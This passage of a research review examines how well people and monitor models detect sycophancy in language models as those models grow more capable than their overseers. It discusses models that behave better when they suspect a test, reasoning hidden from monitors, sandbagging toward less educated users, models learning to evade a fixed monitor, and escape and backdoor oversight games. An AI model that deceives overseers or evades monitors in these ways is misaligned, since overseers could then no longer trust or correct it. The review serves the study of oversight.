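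Suppose a model panders in 30% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see pandering in only 0.04 × 30% = 1.2% of conversations. The chance that 100 tests show none at all is then

0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

A model that never panders would always pass, so a clean result is only about three times as likely from it as from a model that panders to nearly a third of its real users. Without the suspicion, the pandering model would almost certainly have failed.

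This is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as usual. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false belief influenced models just as much when the models knew the user would never see the answer. If pandering is a habit, a model may keep doing it even when it suspects a test. But some models do adapt to whoever they think is scoring them. Højmark and colleagues found that whether a late snapshot of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader.

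Testers can set aside conversations in which the model's written reasoning shows suspicion. Gema and colleagues did this, and it barely changed their results. In 11 of their 15 models, fewer than 5% of conversations under any type of cue showed suspicion, though the figure reached 14% for Kimi K2.6. This method only catches suspicion that a model writes down, and models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's measurements on mathematics problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

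### What an ordinary overseer can use

Most people who rely on a chatbot see only the conversation, though some products also show the model's reasoning or a summary of it. In FACE-Eval, the monitor was nearly as accurate with just the conversation and the answer as it was when it could also read the reasoning, which suggests that people who can't see the reasoning lose little.

An ordinary user can't train an observer, but can ask the assistant whether it would have answered differently without their opinion. The AUROC of 0.754 for this question overstates how well it would work for the user, because the researchers read the exact probability that the model gave to "yes", while the user sees only the word. A paired-prompt test is more reliable, and the researchers used one to establish which answers were sycophantic.

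That test is much harder to run when an assistant has read years of the user's emails and notes. A monitor or observer would be most useful in that case, but FACE-Eval found that models were least likely to record their decision when they had to infer the preference from material a tool supplied. Nobody has yet tested the observer in that situation.

Audits also require more access than an ordinary chat provides. The three best tools in AuditBench need control over the raw text the model receives, which developers offer to some programmers but not in an ordinary chat. The successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game also had the model's weights and training data. Most overseers therefore must rely on audits by the developer or by outsiders the developer gives access to.

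## How does detection change as the model pulls further ahead of its overseer?

An audit or monitor that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. People don't improve as fast as models do, so an overseer also needs to know how quickly a method loses or gains accuracy as the gap between them widens.

### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict this with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning:

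overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the model's rating minus the overseer's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. The overseer wins 24% of the time if the model is 200 points ahead, and 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 9% of the time if it is 400 points ahead.

The researchers had up to 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer. The models played both roles and got a separate rating for each. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability. They expected game ratings to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise as general ability increases, and level off once models have mastered the game. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

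| Game | Overseer's task | Rating of more capable overseers | Rating of more capable opponents | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
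| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column predicts how often a chain of overseers would succeed, rather than reporting results from actual matches. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to work. Debate's 51.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

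A chain of overseers helps only when the game favors the overseer. Suppose ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Against a model 400 points more capable, that advantage disappears and the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one model in between, each overseer wins 76% of the time, and both succeed in 0.76² ≈ 58% of cases. A second intermediate model lowers the total to 56% because more steps can fail. If the overseer had no initial advantage, checking the strongest model directly would work 9% of the time, and adding a step would reduce this to 6%.

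The predictions for a 400-point gap go beyond the data, since the models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The researchers assumed that the fitted lines continue without flattening and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. They also told the opponents to deceive rather than training them to, and a trained model might deceive better. Chatbot Arena ratings are a questionable measure of ability here because they come from public votes, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found slightly favor agreeable answers.

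None of the games involves pandering, so the percentages can't serve as estimates of how often an overseer would catch it.

### Worse answers for people who seem less able

A more capable model might also adjust its answers to how much the overseer appears to know. Perez and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by placing a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions about common misconceptions. They reported that models gave more wrong answers to the "very uneducated" user, which they called *sandbagging*. Their models weren't publicly available, and they didn't report how the models answered without a biography.

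Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added that comparison. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described a less educated person. On school science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude. Part of Claude's drop came from refusing to answer, which it did almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal, Claude said the terminology seemed outside the user's "life experiences in your small village".

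The researchers suggest that human ratings may be responsible. Raters who know little about a subject probably reward answers that confirm what they believe, so a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, did not find the effect. They gave 750 reasoning problems to six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and average accuracy differed by 0.1% between the two kinds of user. The type of question may explain the disagreement. A question about a misconception has a popular wrong answer that a model can attribute to an uneducated user, while most reasoning problems have no such answer. If so, the effect is closer to pandering to a presumed belief than to a general loss of effort.

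*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee et al., 2025) tested a wider range of invented users and found mixed results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 53.8% of difficult science questions correctly for users with an advanced reading level and 48.5% for those with the lowest. On short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 31.5% with no user description to 14.5% for a credulous user and 16.0% for a skeptical one. A model taking advantage of people who don't check would have treated those two users differently. Accuracy generally varied less between users in more advanced models.

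The newest results suggest the opposite. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, how to quit smoking. Five of the six gave self-described experts fewer of seven basic kinds of medical fact than they gave novices. Sonnet averaged 2.7 for experts and 4.2 for novices, perhaps because it assumed that experts knew the basics. The invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the cause.

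Models of 2026 therefore still change the content of an answer to suit the person asking. But the clearest evidence that less educated people get more false answers comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Yousefi and colleagues counted missing facts, not false ones, and didn't vary education separately. Developers can check their own models by asking each question as an apparent expert and as an apparent novice. If only experts test a model that can detect their expertise, they may never see the answers it gives other people.

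### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Since people can't keep up, developers increasingly use models as overseers. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a model and its overseer are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A simple measure of similarity is how far they exceed that figure, as a share of the largest possible excess:

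similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the overseer and the model match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The overseer then shares 55% of the model's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

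They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 67%, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Across all the judges, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, so better models earning better scores explained much of the relationship, but not all of it.

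These are correlations in multiple-choice tests, and the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities. But if the trend continues, replacing a weak overseer with a stronger model will remove fewer errors than the new overseer's accuracy suggests. A person who holds a common misconception might then get the same wrong answer from the assistant and from the model checking it.

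### Errors in places the overseer can't see

A strong model might also behave well where its overseer is knowledgeable and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this pattern in models learning to pick the less harmful of two replies:

1. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels.
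2. They repeated the second model's training with a conflicting goal added, such as being helpful.
3. They collected the test questions that the strong model had got right before and now got wrong.
4. They calculated what share of these concerned things that the strong model knew and the weak one didn't. A model "knew" an answer if it gave the right one at least 75% confidence after training on correct labels.

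In the first set of experiments, the share was around 20% or more in every case and sometimes above 50%. It rose as the gap between the two models widened. Some increase is inevitable, because a stronger model knows more that its overseer doesn't, but the share grew faster than this gap in knowledge. Training a middle-sized model first and letting it supervise the strong one reduced the share somewhat. Using only the labels that the weak model got right with high confidence didn't help.

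Yang and colleagues call this deception and suggest that strong models can detect what their overseers don't know. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the weak model's labels are unreliable or missing where its knowledge is lacking, so the strong model learns those answers less firmly and a conflicting goal changes them first. The errors are hidden from the overseer either way, but only a model that tracks what its overseer doesn't know could learn to produce them deliberately.

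*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) counts cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak model is uncertain, which doesn't require determining the strong model's motives. Its broader measure adds cases where both models are confidently wrong. The added cases are closer to pandering, since the strong model may have learned its overseer's mistake.

An overseer that keeps learning may do better than a fixed one. In the role-playing tasks in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), training models against a fixed monitor reduced deception at first, but deception then rose sharply as the models found more elaborate ways around the monitor. When the researchers kept updating the monitor, deception ended up low, even though the monitor was weaker than the model.

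Detection also has to change what the overseer does. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one model try to sell another a used car with a failing transmission that would cost about $6,000 to replace. The seller had instructions to hide the fault. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer of any concealment. Buyers walked away more often after warnings, but weaker buyers often still accepted bad deals. An overseer who learns that an answer is sycophantic faces a similar problem, because knowing this doesn't tell them the right answer.

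### Why stronger models could make oversight easier

Larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but they are also better at criticizing answers. Saunders and colleagues found both effects in 2022, as Elasky and colleagues note. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. Those three pairs were the most capable, but their judges also checked the critic's objections.

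Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to confirm the result. On such tasks, an overseer can still check the answers of a much more capable model. There is no comparable way to check advice about a career or a medical decision, and people are more likely to hope for a particular answer.

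Two of the games that Engels and colleagues ran suggest that the ability to mislead doesn't always grow with general ability. In the debate game, more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges, while more capable judges reached better verdicts. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often wrote flawed programs that worked as intended, but overseers found those programs no harder to spot. These were small experiments with models from early 2025 or before, and none of the models had trained against the overseer. Wen and colleagues found that such training can make a model's mistakes more convincing without making the model more capable.

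### Does help grow faster than the ability to please?

To learn how detection changes as models pull further ahead, researchers would need to measure how much pandering gets past an overseer who has the best help available, and repeat the measurement with each new generation of models. Neither the amount of pandering nor the quality of the critics is enough by itself to answer the question. The figures in this example are invented.

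| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change to match the overseer's wrong belief | 20% | 12% |
| Share of those that the overseer accepts without help | 60% | 90% |
| Share that the overseer accepts with help | 40% | 75% |
| All answers in which pandering succeeds despite help | 8% | 9% |

The newer model panders less and help still makes a difference, but slightly more pandering succeeds. A developer who reported only the first row would conclude that the problem was shrinking.

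Experiments should keep the overseers' knowledge fixed while their critics, probes and monitors improve along with the model. Engels and colleagues let the overseers themselves become more capable, but a person's rating in a game like theirs could rise only through better help. Researchers could design a game in which the model wins by getting a person to accept an answer that matches their mistaken belief, then compare how fast the ratings of assisted people and of models rise.

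They would also have to include cases where the overseer is right, since someone who rejects every welcome answer would catch all the pandering but also reject all genuine agreement. Asking overseers for their reasons would help. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges can do worse on harder questions because they are struggling or because models are persuading them with false arguments. Judges who are merely struggling make mistakes in no particular direction. If overseers increasingly accept answers that match their own beliefs, and repeat the model's faulty arguments in their explanations, the model's ability to please them is growing faster than the help they receive.
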